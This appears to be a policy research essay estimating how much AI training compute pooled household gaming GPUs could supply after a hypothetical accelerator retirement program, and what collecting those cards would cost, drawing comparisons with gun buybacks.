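The trend also starts from a very small run. Dividing Epoch AI's upper figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP by 600,000 gives 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 can perform in about four hours at 40 percent utilization. Much of the growth therefore came from moving beyond small experiments, which developers can do only once. Further growth requires them to find much more hardware.

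Recent runs have grown more slowly. Compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. That is no faster than the frontier, so pooled runs would never catch up at that rate. Growth of 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2026, five times the size of Covenant-72B. No run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have been completed since. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one big project could raise the growth rate, but the 2026 runs do not support continued 20-fold growth.

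There is even less evidence of a trend among training runs that used gaming cards. The best-documented of these, Pluralis-8B, used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did a year and a half earlier.

### Optimists and skeptics

The companies behind these projects see the results as an early step toward training much larger models. Prime Intellect's team concluded from INTELLECT-1 that networks of GPUs around the world could train frontier models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* suggests that many researchers underestimate the progress so far. Will Squires, the chief executive of Macrocosmos, replied "too slow" to a prediction that the company's system would reach a trillion parameters between late 2026 and mid-2027, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*.

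Cruz also argues that pooled training is becoming economically attractive. He calculates that renting the 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion-100B costs $20 an hour, compared with $50 for the eight B200s a Covenant-72B participant needed. But the A100s together have less than a third of the B200s' combined rated speed, so each unit of computing power costs more.

Some researchers doubt that pooled training can grow far enough. Cruz recalls debating a leading researcher who compared it to "fighting gravity", and he admits that many in the field agree. Cruz himself sees no practical way to train a frontier model by the method used for Covenant-72B, because of its memory requirements and because each added participant helps less. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology and expects better compression to make much larger runs possible. It mainly doubts that the organizers can attract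 enough computing power, since the leading AI companies can afford more efficient data centers.

Although Prime Intellect had experience with pooled training, it used a conventional, central cluster to train its next model, INTELLECT-3, which was larger than INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success could prepare the way for larger pooled runs.

Gaming cards are a later goal for Macrocosmos. Cruz plans first to mix different kinds of GPUs, then to use rented machines that may be withdrawn at short notice, then to let strangers contribute machines, and only then to add consumer hardware. The company already runs a demonstration called Train at Home, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed and quality.

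## How large a pooled run could become

Nobody has tried to pool millions of gaming cards, so the size of such a run can only be worked out by multiplication:

compute = cards in existence × share enlisted × share of time online × rate × utilization × time ÷ penalty

The terms before the division sign give the number of operations the cards perform. Dividing by the penalty converts that number into the compute a conventional run would need to train an equally good model. The penalty is needed because training becomes less effective as more copies of the model train separately.

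Suppose 5 percent of the 200 million desktop cards take part for 100 days. If these 10 million cards each run at 50 trillion FLOP/s, stay online half the time and achieve 30 percent utilization, together they perform 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The only guide to the penalty is the measured 1.5-fold loss in going from one node to eight. If every further eightfold increase in nodes brings the same 1.5-fold loss, the penalty for M nodes is M^0.195. This is 6 for 10,000 nodes, a figure Epoch AI also gives, and 23 for 10 million. The run would then be equivalent to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of conventional training, roughly the amount used for GPT-4.

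The penalty is the least certain number in this estimate. This run has more than a million times as many nodes as Google's experiments, so small differences in the estimated loss compound. The lower and higher estimates, factors of about 1.3 and 1.6 per eightfold increase in nodes, give penalties of 8 and 38. The run would then range from 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP down to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend might also break down long before 10 million nodes.

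### Cards in groups

The example also assumes that every card holds a complete model. A 12 GB card can train at most 3 billion parameters, even with the optimizer's data in main memory. Training a model that small with 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 36 quadrillion tokens of text, about 2,400 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. A model suited to this much compute has hundreds of billions of parameters, so each copy would have to be split across a group of cards.

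Grouping cards lowers the penalty, which depends on the number of copies of the model, but splitting the model across cards slows them down. Pluralis measured about 20 percent utilization in the stages that outsiders could join, and most of those outsiders had better machines than an ordinary household. The average desktop card is also slower than 50 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the earlier total of 6.5 million H100-equivalents by 200 million cards gives 32 trillion FLOP/s per card. Assuming that cards are online half the time is also generous for people who use their computers during the day and switch them off when they travel.

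The table assumes 32 trillion FLOP/s per card, 20 percent utilization and eight hours of use a day, again for 100 days. It also assumes that half of each card's 12 GB is available for the model, enough for 1.5 billion parameters, so a 500-billion-parameter model takes 333 cards. The model in each row is about the right size for the run's final compute.

| Cards enlisted | Share of all cards | Parameters | Copies at once | Operations performed | Penalty | Conventional equivalent (FLOP) |
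|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 100 billion | 1,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 | 9.6 × 10²³ |
| 2 million | 1% | 250 billion | 4,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 million | 5% | 500 billion | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 million | 10% | 700 billion | 14,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 200 million | 100% | 1.8 trillion | 56,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

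With 10 million cards the result is almost the same as before, because the smaller number of copies happens to offset the slower cards, shorter hours and lower utilization. An organizer who attracted only owners of midrange cards or better could roughly double these figures. A year-long run would almost quadruple them.

If returning computers still needed almost seven hours before they contributed fully, as in Pluralis's run, the number of operations in the table would fall by a factor of about eight. To avoid this, an organizer would need a much faster way to bring computers back into the run.

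The other problem is delay within each group. Its cards work on a piece of text one after another, so a forward and backward pass through the model takes as long as it would on a single card. With 500 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens, a pass takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. An average card would need more than six minutes at its rated speed, or 16 minutes at 40 percent of that speed. At the slower speed, a hundred days allows about 9,000 passes and therefore about 9,000 updates, compared with 235,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

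To use all its cards, the run would have to process almost 7 billion tokens per update, over 100 times DeepSeek-V3's batch. The formula from Charles and colleagues allows only about 21 times as much text for 10,000 copies as for one, so the penalty of 6 is probably too low. Shorter pieces of text or faster cards would help. An RTX 4090 completes the pass in a fifth of the time, but only about 6 million RTX 4090s and 5090s are in use.

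### Volunteers

Many people will lend a computer to a good cause without pay. Folding@home had 2 million devices during the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteers used them to simulate the virus's proteins, according to *GPT@home*, an essay from Gensyn, a company that builds software for pooled training. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, had more than 5 million participants at its peak.

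Epoch AI multiplies Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 100 days and gets a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Folding@home reached that peak running simulations, not training a model. Each volunteer's computer worked on a separate piece of the simulation and sent back the result, so it never had to wait for another computer, and if it dropped out, only its own piece was late. A training run of that size would lose time to communication and some of its remaining value to the penalty. A penalty of 5 alone would reduce the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁴.

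On the other hand, gaming cards have become much faster at the matrix arithmetic that training needs, and many of Folding@home's devices contributed only a CPU. In the table, two million of today's average cards produce the equivalent of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both approaches put a volunteer project of Folding@home's size at several times 10²⁴ FLOP, well short of GPT-4's training compute.

Gensyn thinks volunteer projects can only grow so large because participants pay for everything themselves. The 20,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 had almost three times Folding@home's peak rated speed, and the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model had more than six times. Participation also depends on sympathy for the cause. Folding@home grew fastest when millions of people were stuck at home and wanted to help fight a disease. A training run that governments had banned as a danger to everyone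 would appeal to fewer people, although some would see it as a defense of free access to AI.

### Miners

Payment attracts more hardware. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum rewarded people for running a guessing calculation on GPUs. The network peaked earlier that year at about 10¹⁵ guesses per second. An RTX 3080 made about 100 million per second and the older Radeon RX 580 about 30 million, so reaching the peak with GPUs alone would have taken between 10 and 33 million cards. At an average of 50 million guesses per second, it would have taken 20 million cards, a tenth of the desktop cards now in use. The true number was somewhat lower because some miners used specialized machines.

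A single payment scheme may therefore have drawn in more cards than the 10 million in the example. But mining suited scattered cards far better than training does. Miners exchanged very little data, so a card on a slow connection could earn nearly as much as one in a data center. Mining also needed no more than 8 GB of memory. Many miners bought cards to mine with and ran them in warehouses where electricity was cheap. Those cards should be counted with the racked clusters, and nobody knows what share of all mining cards were in gaming PCs.

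Bitcoin is a much weaker precedent for household cards. Its miners use chips that can only do Bitcoin's calculation. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion and estimates that the same money could build a data center able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This indicates how much capital a digital reward can attract, but after a retirement program, investors couldn't buy accelerators. At the launch price, $30 billion would buy 15 million RTX 5090s, several times as many as gamers own, and anyone buying on that scale would put them in racks.

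Epoch AI concludes from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that pooled networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large as they are now, enough for runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The upper end of each range depends on Bitcoin. A run with 50 times the compute of the largest one Epoch AI counted would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as the total calculated for 10 million cards.

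### What an owner could earn

If a PC with an RTX 5070 draws 350 watts in total, it uses about 6 cents of electricity an hour at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the average price for American households. Lending it for eight hours a night over 100 nights would cost the owner about $48.

An organizer who can rent accelerators has little reason to pay that much. Cruz's price of $50 an hour for eight B200s is about $2.75 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, an RTX 5070 running at its rated speed would do 17 cents' worth of work an hour. If the card achieves half the utilization of an accelerator in a data center, its work is worth less than 9 cents, and a penalty of 6 reduces this to 1.4 cents, about a quarter of the cost of its electricity. Mining Ethereum earned the owner of a midrange card several dollars a day for much of 2021.

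This helps explain why paid networks have attracted so few gaming cards, but it is weak evidence about a world without accelerators, where computing power would be scarce and its price could rise many times over. Paying 10 million owners twice the cost of their electricity would take about $950 million, which a government or a very large company could afford. If the run were illegal, a company would still have trouble spending the money, because it would have to advertise to millions of strangers and then pay them.

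### A state

A government could pay device owners to join a pooled run, appeal to their patriotism or order them to take part. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander's July 2026 defense of Plan A, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Alexander finds it barely possible to imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and argues that it couldn't do so secretly.

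The world has billions of phones and computers, so the 5 percent in Plan A's estimate amounts to hundreds of millions of devices, most of them much slower than a gaming card. Epoch AI's comparison with the largest pooled runs suggests that training Grok 4 took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right and frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest now take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten percent of the gaming cards would perform less than a tenth as many operations, even before the penalty. Plan A's estimate must therefore include a lot of computing power outside gaming cards, or rest on more generous assumptions about how well an organizer could use the hardware.

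Alexander's point about secrecy is convincing for a project of that size. Owners notice when their computers run hot every night, and security researchers would soon examine software that had spread to hundreds of millions of devices. A smaller project is harder to rule out. In the table, a run worth about 10²⁴ FLOP takes 200,000 cards, far fewer than the number of devices in Folding@home. Its organizer would still have to recruit many strangers, and some of them would tell others about it.

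A state that had openly left an agreement could pool cards without secrecy, but it would have little reason to. If it could order 10 million people to lend their cards, it could probably confiscate them instead. Installed in data centers and running continuously at 30 percent utilization, 10 million average cards would perform 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, 27 times the conventional equivalent of the pooled run. The node-count penalty would mostly disappear because the cards would have a fast network. The cards alone would need about 1.5 gigawatts, and foreign governments could find and threaten the buildings. A state that feared an attack might therefore prefer to leave the cards scattered. Apart from that case, pooling is mainly useful to volunteers and companies, who can't take other people's cards.

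### Two yardsticks

A pooled run using every desktop gaming card in the world would be equivalent to only about a tenth of the largest current training runs. This is the right comparison for a country worried about falling behind a rival, and the fraction will probably be smaller next year.

The question for a retirement program is whether pooled runs could reach a fixed level of danger, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. That limit counts operations and makes no allowance for inefficient methods. On the table's assumptions, about 54,000 cards, less than 0.03 percent of the stock, would exceed it in 100 days.

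Exceeding the limit would not necessarily be dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute, and anyone can download it. Volunteers who spent 100 days training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and today's methods would probably end up with a worse model than they could have downloaded for free at the start. A pooled run creates a new danger when it produces a model more capable than those already in circulation. Nobody knows how much compute that takes, and the amount depends on the training method.

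An organizer could also start with one of those models and improve it through reinforcement learning. The node-count penalty doesn't apply to cards that only write answers, so a much larger share of their work would be useful. The number of cards would instead be limited by the central cluster that calculates the updates. INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much computation for writing answers as for calculating updates. At that ratio, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could use only about 2,000 average gaming cards. Using more cards would require a larger cluster or a method that needs more answers for each update.

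### What would be left after retirement

Once the known accelerators were gone, gaming cards could be the largest stock of computing power outside government control. *Introducing Plan A*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Plan A's designers expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If a retirement program did equally well with the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, it would miss about 465,000. The desktop gaming cards have 14 times as much theoretical computing power.

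The comparison is very different when measured by the size of the training run someone could carry out. If one operator held all the missing accelerators, which is unlikely, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That is about 50 times the conventional equivalent of a pooled run with 10 million gaming cards, and more than three times that of a run with all 200 million. Even a tenth of the missing accelerators, in a single data center, would outperform the 10 million cards. The operator would also need far fewer collaborators. As long as hundreds of thousands of accelerators are unaccounted for, they are a greater threat than pooled gaming cards.

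The balance could shift toward gaming cards as the missing accelerators wear out. If manufacturers kept making gaming cards, owners would replace theirs with faster ones. Alexander expects the computing power of consumer hardware to grow slowly. At the current pace, it would double by the mid-2030s, although an AI-driven economic boom could make that happen sooner. Plan A treats such a boom as a risk that would call for new restrictions on consumer hardware.

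### Better algorithms

Better training methods could increase a pooled run's capability much faster. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run pooling 10 million cards, which would supply 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, could match today's frontier in about four and a half years with no additional cards. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Matching today's frontier would take seven years if methods improved twofold a year and three years if they improved fivefold.

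These rates are for training. Alexander mentions a much faster decline of 98 percent a year in the price of running AI models, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and smaller models, so it can't replace the training rates in the calculation.

There are good reasons to expect slower progress after a retirement program. The past rate comes from a period when developers had more chips each year to test their ideas, and without accelerators they could test far fewer ideas. Some improvements also save the most compute in very large runs, so a pooled run might gain less from them. But a few gaming cards are enough for experiments on small models, and a method discovered that way can spread as easily as any other text.

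Policy would also affect the rate. Scher and colleagues would restrict research. Plan A, as Alexander describes it, would instead ban new open-weight models but require AI companies to publish the research behind their own, so that any company with the same amount of compute could build something comparable. The publication requirement is meant to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but organizers of pooled runs, whose main shortage is compute, could also use every published improvement.

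## What collecting household cards would cost

Buying and destroying every desktop gaming card in the world would cost roughly $80 to $100 billion, about a tenth of what the world's AI accelerators would cost at the price of a new H100. Governments could raise that much money, but they would have far more trouble getting people to hand over the cards.

### Payments to owners

Compensation would probably start from used prices, which have risen most for the cards a retirement program would most want to collect. In late 2026 a used RTX 4090 cost at least $3,000, an RTX 3090 about $1,500 and an RTX 3080 about $400, according to a survey by the site XDA-Developers, reported in UNIAN's *Експерти назвали 6 вживаних відеокарт* (2026). Three years earlier the same cards sold on eBay for an average of $1,704, $704 and $401, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). The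 two cards with 24 GB of memory have roughly doubled in price, while the RTX 3080, which has 10 GB, costs about the same. Engadget's *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (2026) attributes some of the demand for large-memory cards to people who run AI models at home.

The price of the RTX 5090 is harder to estimate. New cards were selling for about $4,700 in August 2026, 2.35 times the launch price, according to HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* (2026) describes a Canadian reseller asking up to $7,000 for one in November, but it also cites a report that resale prices had just fallen 21 percent in two weeks.

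The table applies these prices to the 200 million desktop cards, grouped into the same classes as before. It assumes that the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, like the RTX 3080, still cost about what they did in 2023. For the RTX 5070, it uses the $549 launch price listed in Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026). The GTX 1080 Ti, one of the fastest cards without Tensor Cores, costs about $200 used, according to BGR's *5 Nvidia GPUs That Are Still Worth Buying Used In 2026* (2026), so the table uses $100 for a typical card without them.

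| Class | Cards | Payment per card | Total payments | Payment per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Tensor Cores | 40 million | $100 | $4.0 billion | – |
| Like the RTX 3060 | 70 million | $220 | $15.4 billion | $8,500 |
| Like the RTX 4060 | 50 million | $280 | $14.0 billion | $9,200 |
| Like the RTX 5070 | 34 million | $550 | $18.7 billion | $8,800 |
| RTX 4090 | 4 million | $3,000 | $12.0 billion | $18,000 |
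| RTX 5090 | 2 million | $4,700 | $9.4 billion | $22,200 |
| Total | 200 million | – | $73.5 billion | $11,200 |

The two top models, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, hold 17 percent of the computing power but would account for 29 percent of the cost. Their cost also depends heavily on when they are bought. At the RTX 4090's 2023 price and the RTX 5090's launch price, all 6 million cards would cost $10.8 billion, half the figure in the table. If every RTX 5090 sold for $7,000, the same 6 million cards would cost $26 billion.

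Used prices also give only a minimum estimate of the cost. Anyone who valued a card at less than its market price could already have sold it, so most owners presumably want their cards more than the money. A large buyback would also push prices up unless governments fixed them in advance. Australia had an expert committee draw up a single price list for its 1996 gun buyback so that owners couldn't shop around among the states. Gaming cards would need a worldwide list, because owners could easily mail them to whichever country paid most.

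Including gaming laptops would roughly double the cost. Manufacturers normally solder a laptop's GPU to the main circuit board, so officials would have to take the whole computer. If there are 100 million gaming laptops and owners accept $700 each, buying them would cost $70 billion, or $28,000 per H100-equivalent.

### Testing and destroying the cards

Gun buybacks give some idea of what such a scheme would cost to run. Britain spent £8 million on administration when it bought back more than 162,000 handguns in 1997, according to Reuter and Mouzos's *Australia* (2003). That was about $70 per gun, perhaps $140 in today's money. New Zealand's police expected to spend up to NZ$35 million administering a buyback of semi-automatic guns in 2019, nearly twice what they had budgeted, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020).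 For 61,332 guns, that is about NZ$570 each, or roughly US$370.

Gaming cards should be cheaper to handle than guns, because owners could mail them in and staff wouldn't have to check whether they were loaded. Nearly two-thirds of New Zealand's administrative spending up to the end of 2019 went on computing, consultants and other professional services, and a larger scheme could spread those costs over many more items. The estimate below allows $40 per card for postage, about ten minutes of testing, and shredding, with Britain's $140 as the upper figure.

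Workshops already move GPU and memory chips from gaming cards to other boards, so a dishonest seller could hand in an empty board, keep the chips and collect the payment. An official would therefore have to run each card and confirm its model before destroying it.

The cards would also have to be destroyed thoroughly. Queensland's law at first let owners take "inoperable" guns off the register. Two dealers used this rule to sell a substantial number of guns, which people in other states reassembled. New Zealand's police bent and crushed each gun in three places at the collection event, later shredded it, and searched the shredded metal for recognizable pieces. Graphics cards would need similar care, since a snapped circuit board can still carry an intact chip.

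| Program | Cards | Payments | Handling | H100-equivalents removed | Total cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All desktop gaming cards | 200 million | $73.5 billion | $8–28 billion | 6.5 million | $12,500–15,500 |
| RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 only | 6 million | $21.4 billion | $0.2–0.8 billion | 1.1 million | about $20,000 |
| Cards above one H100-equivalent | none | $0 | $0 | 0 | – |

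No gaming card would qualify for the last program, since even the RTX 5090 falls far short of one H100-equivalent. The RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, which came out a little over two years earlier. At that pace, gaming cards would take about 15 years to match an H100.

Excluding the 40 million cards without Tensor Cores from the most expensive program would save $6 billion to $10 billion and leave almost no computing power uncollected.

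### Compared with buying accelerators

Scher and colleagues estimate that a new H100 costs about $31,000, while *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price at $40,000. At the lower price, the 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 would cost $960 billion. That total is probably too high, because newer accelerators do more work per dollar and used ones should sell for less. But the price would have to fall by half before accelerators were as cheap to remove as gaming cards per unit of rated computing power.

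However, rated power is a poor measure of what this spending would achieve. A pooled run using all 200 million cards for 100 days would match about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of conventional training, as estimated earlier. About 130,000 H100s in a data center could do the same work in the same time at 40 percent utilization. Governments would therefore spend between $630,000 and $790,000 for each H100's worth of training capacity they removed, at least 20 times the price of a new H100.

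The rated figure is more accurate for cards that someone might install in a data center, but a program could pay for millions of them and still leave enough to build a cluster.

### What gun buybacks achieved

Governments have rarely asked households to give up something durable that they bought legally. Gun buybacks are the best-documented cases.

Australia's gun buyback followed the 1996 Port Arthur mass shooting, which killed 35 people. The federal and state governments banned self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. By the end of September 1997, owners had handed in 643,726 guns for about A$320 million. A later table in Reuter and Mouzos gives slightly higher totals of 659,940 guns and A$359.6 million.

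The share of banned guns that owners surrendered is much less certain. Estimates range from 40 to 80 percent, because nobody knew how many there had been. In Tasmania, where the shooting happened, the police estimated 90 percent. In New South Wales and Queensland, where gun owners had more political influence, the share may have been only half. Victoria had better records, with 220,000 registered guns of the banned types. Owners there handed in about 210,000, but a fifth of those had never been registered. Reuter and Mouzos put the surrender rate for registered guns at about 70 percent, though their figures work out to 76 percent.

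New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after attacks on two Christchurch mosques in 2019. The police estimated that the ban covered anywhere from about 55,000 to 240,000 guns, so the 61,332 that owners handed in or had modified could be nearly all of them or only a quarter. The police had records for just one category, military-style semi-automatics. Owners had handed in 67 percent of these by February 2020, and another 28 percent were still going through an official process, such as an exemption application. Even those records were unreliable. Some owners told the Office of the Auditor-General that the police had asked them for guns they had already surrendered.

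| Buyback | Guns | Payments | Estimated share of banned guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 644,000 | A$320 million | 40–80% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332, including modified guns | About NZ$120 million | 26–100% |
| Canada, individual owners, 2026 | More than 68,000 declared | Up to C$250 million set aside | About half the number funded |

Owners have declared fewer guns under Canada's current compensation program than the government hoped. Officials set aside nearly C$250 million for an estimated 136,000 guns (Global News, *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms*, 2026). Owners had declared about 51,000 a week before the deadline (Bronskill, *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*, 2026), and the final count was just over 68,000 (Public Safety Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses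 closes*, 2026). Declaring a gun is only the first step toward surrendering it.

Australia began another buyback in November 2026, after a mass shooting at Bondi Beach. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported beforehand that owners in New South Wales might return hundreds of thousands of guns. In the first month they surrendered 1,949 and applied to hand in 8,946 more, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The total is less than 1 percent of the state's 1.16 million guns. It is too early to call the scheme a failure, though. Payments are capped at A$1,000 until early 2027 and then rise to as much as A$10,000 for valuable guns, so owners of those guns have good reason to wait.

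Compliance at Australian levels would leave 40 million of the 200 million gaming cards in homes if owners surrendered 80 percent, and 120 million if they surrendered 40 percent. A pooled run worth about 10²⁴ FLOP of conventional training needs 200,000 average cards, or half a percent of those 40 million. A buyback would limit the largest runs, which need a large share of all cards, but it would do little to prevent a run near the limit in MIRI's draft. The people who kept their cards might also be more willing than average to join a forbidden run.

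### How guns differ from gaming cards

Some of the differences suggest that compliance would be lower for gaming cards. Gun owners already needed licenses, so New Zealand's police could telephone many of the people they most wanted to reach. Public horror at a recent massacre also helped. In Australia, 56 percent of people strongly favored the new gun laws. Gaming cards have not killed anyone, so their owners would have to accept an argument about what millions of cards might do together.

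People who gave up a banned gun in Australia's buyback could also keep or buy a different one. More than half of the households with guns had at least two, so the buyback hardly changed the share of households that owned a gun. If a program took all gaming cards, someone who surrendered one would have nothing comparable to replace it with.

On the other hand, a gaming card loses most of its usefulness within ten years, while a gun can work for fifty. If manufacturers stopped selling new cards, the cards owners kept would gradually wear out or become too slow to matter. A single hidden card is also harmless, unlike a single hidden gun. Each surrendered card therefore slightly reduces the danger from pooled runs, even when many owners refuse.

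Collecting cards won't help if new ones stay on sale. Australia had about 3.2 million guns before its buyback, by Reuter and Mouzos' estimate, and the buyback removed about a fifth. The Straits Times' *Australian government says firearms hit a record high in 2025* (2026) reports that the country had 4.1 million by 2025. The population had grown too, but gun numbers recovered even though the law still banned the types the government had bought. Gaming cards would return much sooner, because manufacturers ship 47 million a year, enough to replace all 200 million in a little over four years. Owners could spend their compensation on new cards, so a buyback without a sales ban would mostly pay for upgrades.

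### Electronic waste

Collection rates for old electronics are less encouraging. According to United Nations statistics, only about 22 percent of the world's electronic waste, by weight, was documented as properly collected and recycled in 2022. The rate is only roughly 40 percent in the European Union, even though EU law requires shops and manufacturers to take back old equipment.

The comparison with gaming cards is loose. Recycling schemes usually pay nothing, and owners of old electronics face no penalty for ignoring them. Much of the uncollected waste goes to landfills or scrap dealers instead of staying in homes, and a card crushed in a landfill is no longer a concern. But the low collection rates do show that few people hand in a small device when the collection point is out of the way and keeping it carries no penalty. This matters most for old cards in drawers, whose owners may have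 forgotten them.

Paying for household cards would bring in many of them, but it might also attract the wrong ones. American cities have run voluntary gun buybacks with low fixed prices, and Reuter and Mouzos cite research that people mostly brought in old guns of kinds that young criminals seldom use. A flat payment for any graphics card would similarly draw in broken and obsolete ones, while the owner of a $3,000 RTX 4090 would keep it. Paying market prices would avoid this but give thieves a guaranteed buyer. Thieves may already be interested, since two pallets of RTX 5090s worth about $470,000 went missing from a Brazilian airport in October 2026.

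### Finding the remaining cards

Once the voluntary surrenders ended, officials would have to find the remaining cards without a list of owners. They could assemble a partial list from online shops' sales records, manufacturers' warranty registrations, and data from companies such as Nvidia and Valve, whose software can detect which card a computer contains. But shop records go out of date when someone sells or gives away a card, and the software companies receive no data from computers that stay offline. A large electricity bill would also be poor evidence that someone has a card, because an electric heater could cause it.

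The law would then limit what officials could do with the list. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search a home. A judge must find probable cause to believe that a particular item is there, and a three-year-old receipt is weak evidence of that. Police can't get a warrant to search a whole street just because some of the houses probably contain gaming PCs. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects the home, and countries bound by it must be able to justify a search as necessary and proportionate. Courts might accept a search of the home of someone suspected of assembling a cluster, but it would be far harder to justify searching a teenager's home for one card.

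Confiscating cards without compensation would be cheaper than buying them but would invite lawsuits. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Reuter and Mouzos report a remark by the legal scholar Frank Zimring that a new US gun ban would probably require an offer of compensation, though they mistakenly cite the Fourth Amendment.

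Countries with weaker protections against searches could search homes more freely. This difference would complicate an agreement between the United States and China, since each side would want evidence that the other was collecting its own cards, and neither could easily check hundreds of millions of homes.

Even with a perfect list, the searches would take a lot of police time. Suppose owners held back 30 percent of the 200 million cards, and each search took two officers two hours. Searching 60 million homes would take 240 million hours of police work, or a year's work for 120,000 officers. For the two top models alone, the same assumptions give 1.8 million searches, or a year's work for 3,600 officers. Without reliable addresses, police would have to search many more homes.

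Australia's leniency about unlicensed guns suggests that governments are unlikely to send many people to prison for keeping a graphics card. New South Wales set up a special police unit against illegal gun trafficking, which seized 216 guns in its first 18 months. The maximum sentence there for possessing a banned gun was 14 years in prison. But of 284 people convicted of having a gun without a license, a lesser offense, as their main offense, only 11 went to prison. Most paid fines, which averaged A$439.

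### What owners would lose

A program for all gaming cards would affect close to 200 million owners, and often other people in their households. By comparison, about 573,000 Australians, just over 4 percent of people aged 16 or older, said in a survey that they had handed in a gun during the main year of the country's gun buyback.

Most owners would lose their games, or at least the demanding ones. Some could switch to consoles or to cloud gaming, in which a remote computer runs the game and sends the picture over the internet. But cloud gaming needs data center GPUs, which a retirement program might also take. Film editors and 3D artists also use gaming cards. BGR recommends even the seven-year-old RTX 2080 Super for the modeling program Blender and the video editor Premiere Pro. Scientists would lose the cards in their own laboratories and those that volunteers lend to projects such as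 Folding@home.

People who run AI models at home would lose that option too. According to UNIAN, a used Radeon RX 7900 XTX can run compressed versions of models with 70 billion parameters. At home, users don't have to send their questions to a company, and nobody can withdraw the model. The owners who care most about this privacy and control would probably resist collection most, and they tend to have the cards with the most memory.

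Resistance to collecting household cards could delay or even defeat the wider retirement program, including the collection of accelerators, which hold far more of the computing power that matters. Gun buybacks have met this kind of resistance. In Canada, several provinces, including Ontario and Alberta, opposed the buyback, and owners took their challenge to the 2020 ban to the Supreme Court. The government has since extended its amnesty until 90 days after the court rules, so owners who ignored the buyback face no penalty yet. In Australia, six of the eight states and territories stayed out of the new national scheme, although some set up their own.

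### The argument over Plan A

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, as part of its *AI 2040* scenario, many readers objected to it as a threat to their home computers, even though the plan left those computers alone.

One reader worried about having to register his powerful desktop workstation, though not his phone or laptop. He could accept rules only for hardware too powerful to run from a normal 120-volt outlet. That threshold wouldn't help much, since such an outlet can supply about 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s. Another reader argued that AI chips, unlike uranium enrichment equipment, are only somewhat optimized versions of things that billions of people own. A third complained that her husband would never again be able to buy a useful home computer.

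In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replied that the rules would target chip factories, large customers such as Google, and data centers rather than ordinary hardware. He compared them to American controls on addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies but not most people. He wrote that nobody would take away anyone's current laptop or phone, and that under Plan A, restrictions on consumer hardware would be considered only if production grew far beyond today's level.

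His reply works because Plan A doesn't cover household cards. Governments routinely regulate a few large companies, but a compulsory collection of gaming cards would require the household registers and searches that the critics feared. According to one commenter, a forum connected with the blog had about 250 posts on whether Plan A would stop people building gaming PCs, and roughly one of them pointed out that it wouldn't affect consumer graphics cards. This suggests how quickly the subject could take over a debate about data centers, although one blog's readers are not a representative sample of the public.

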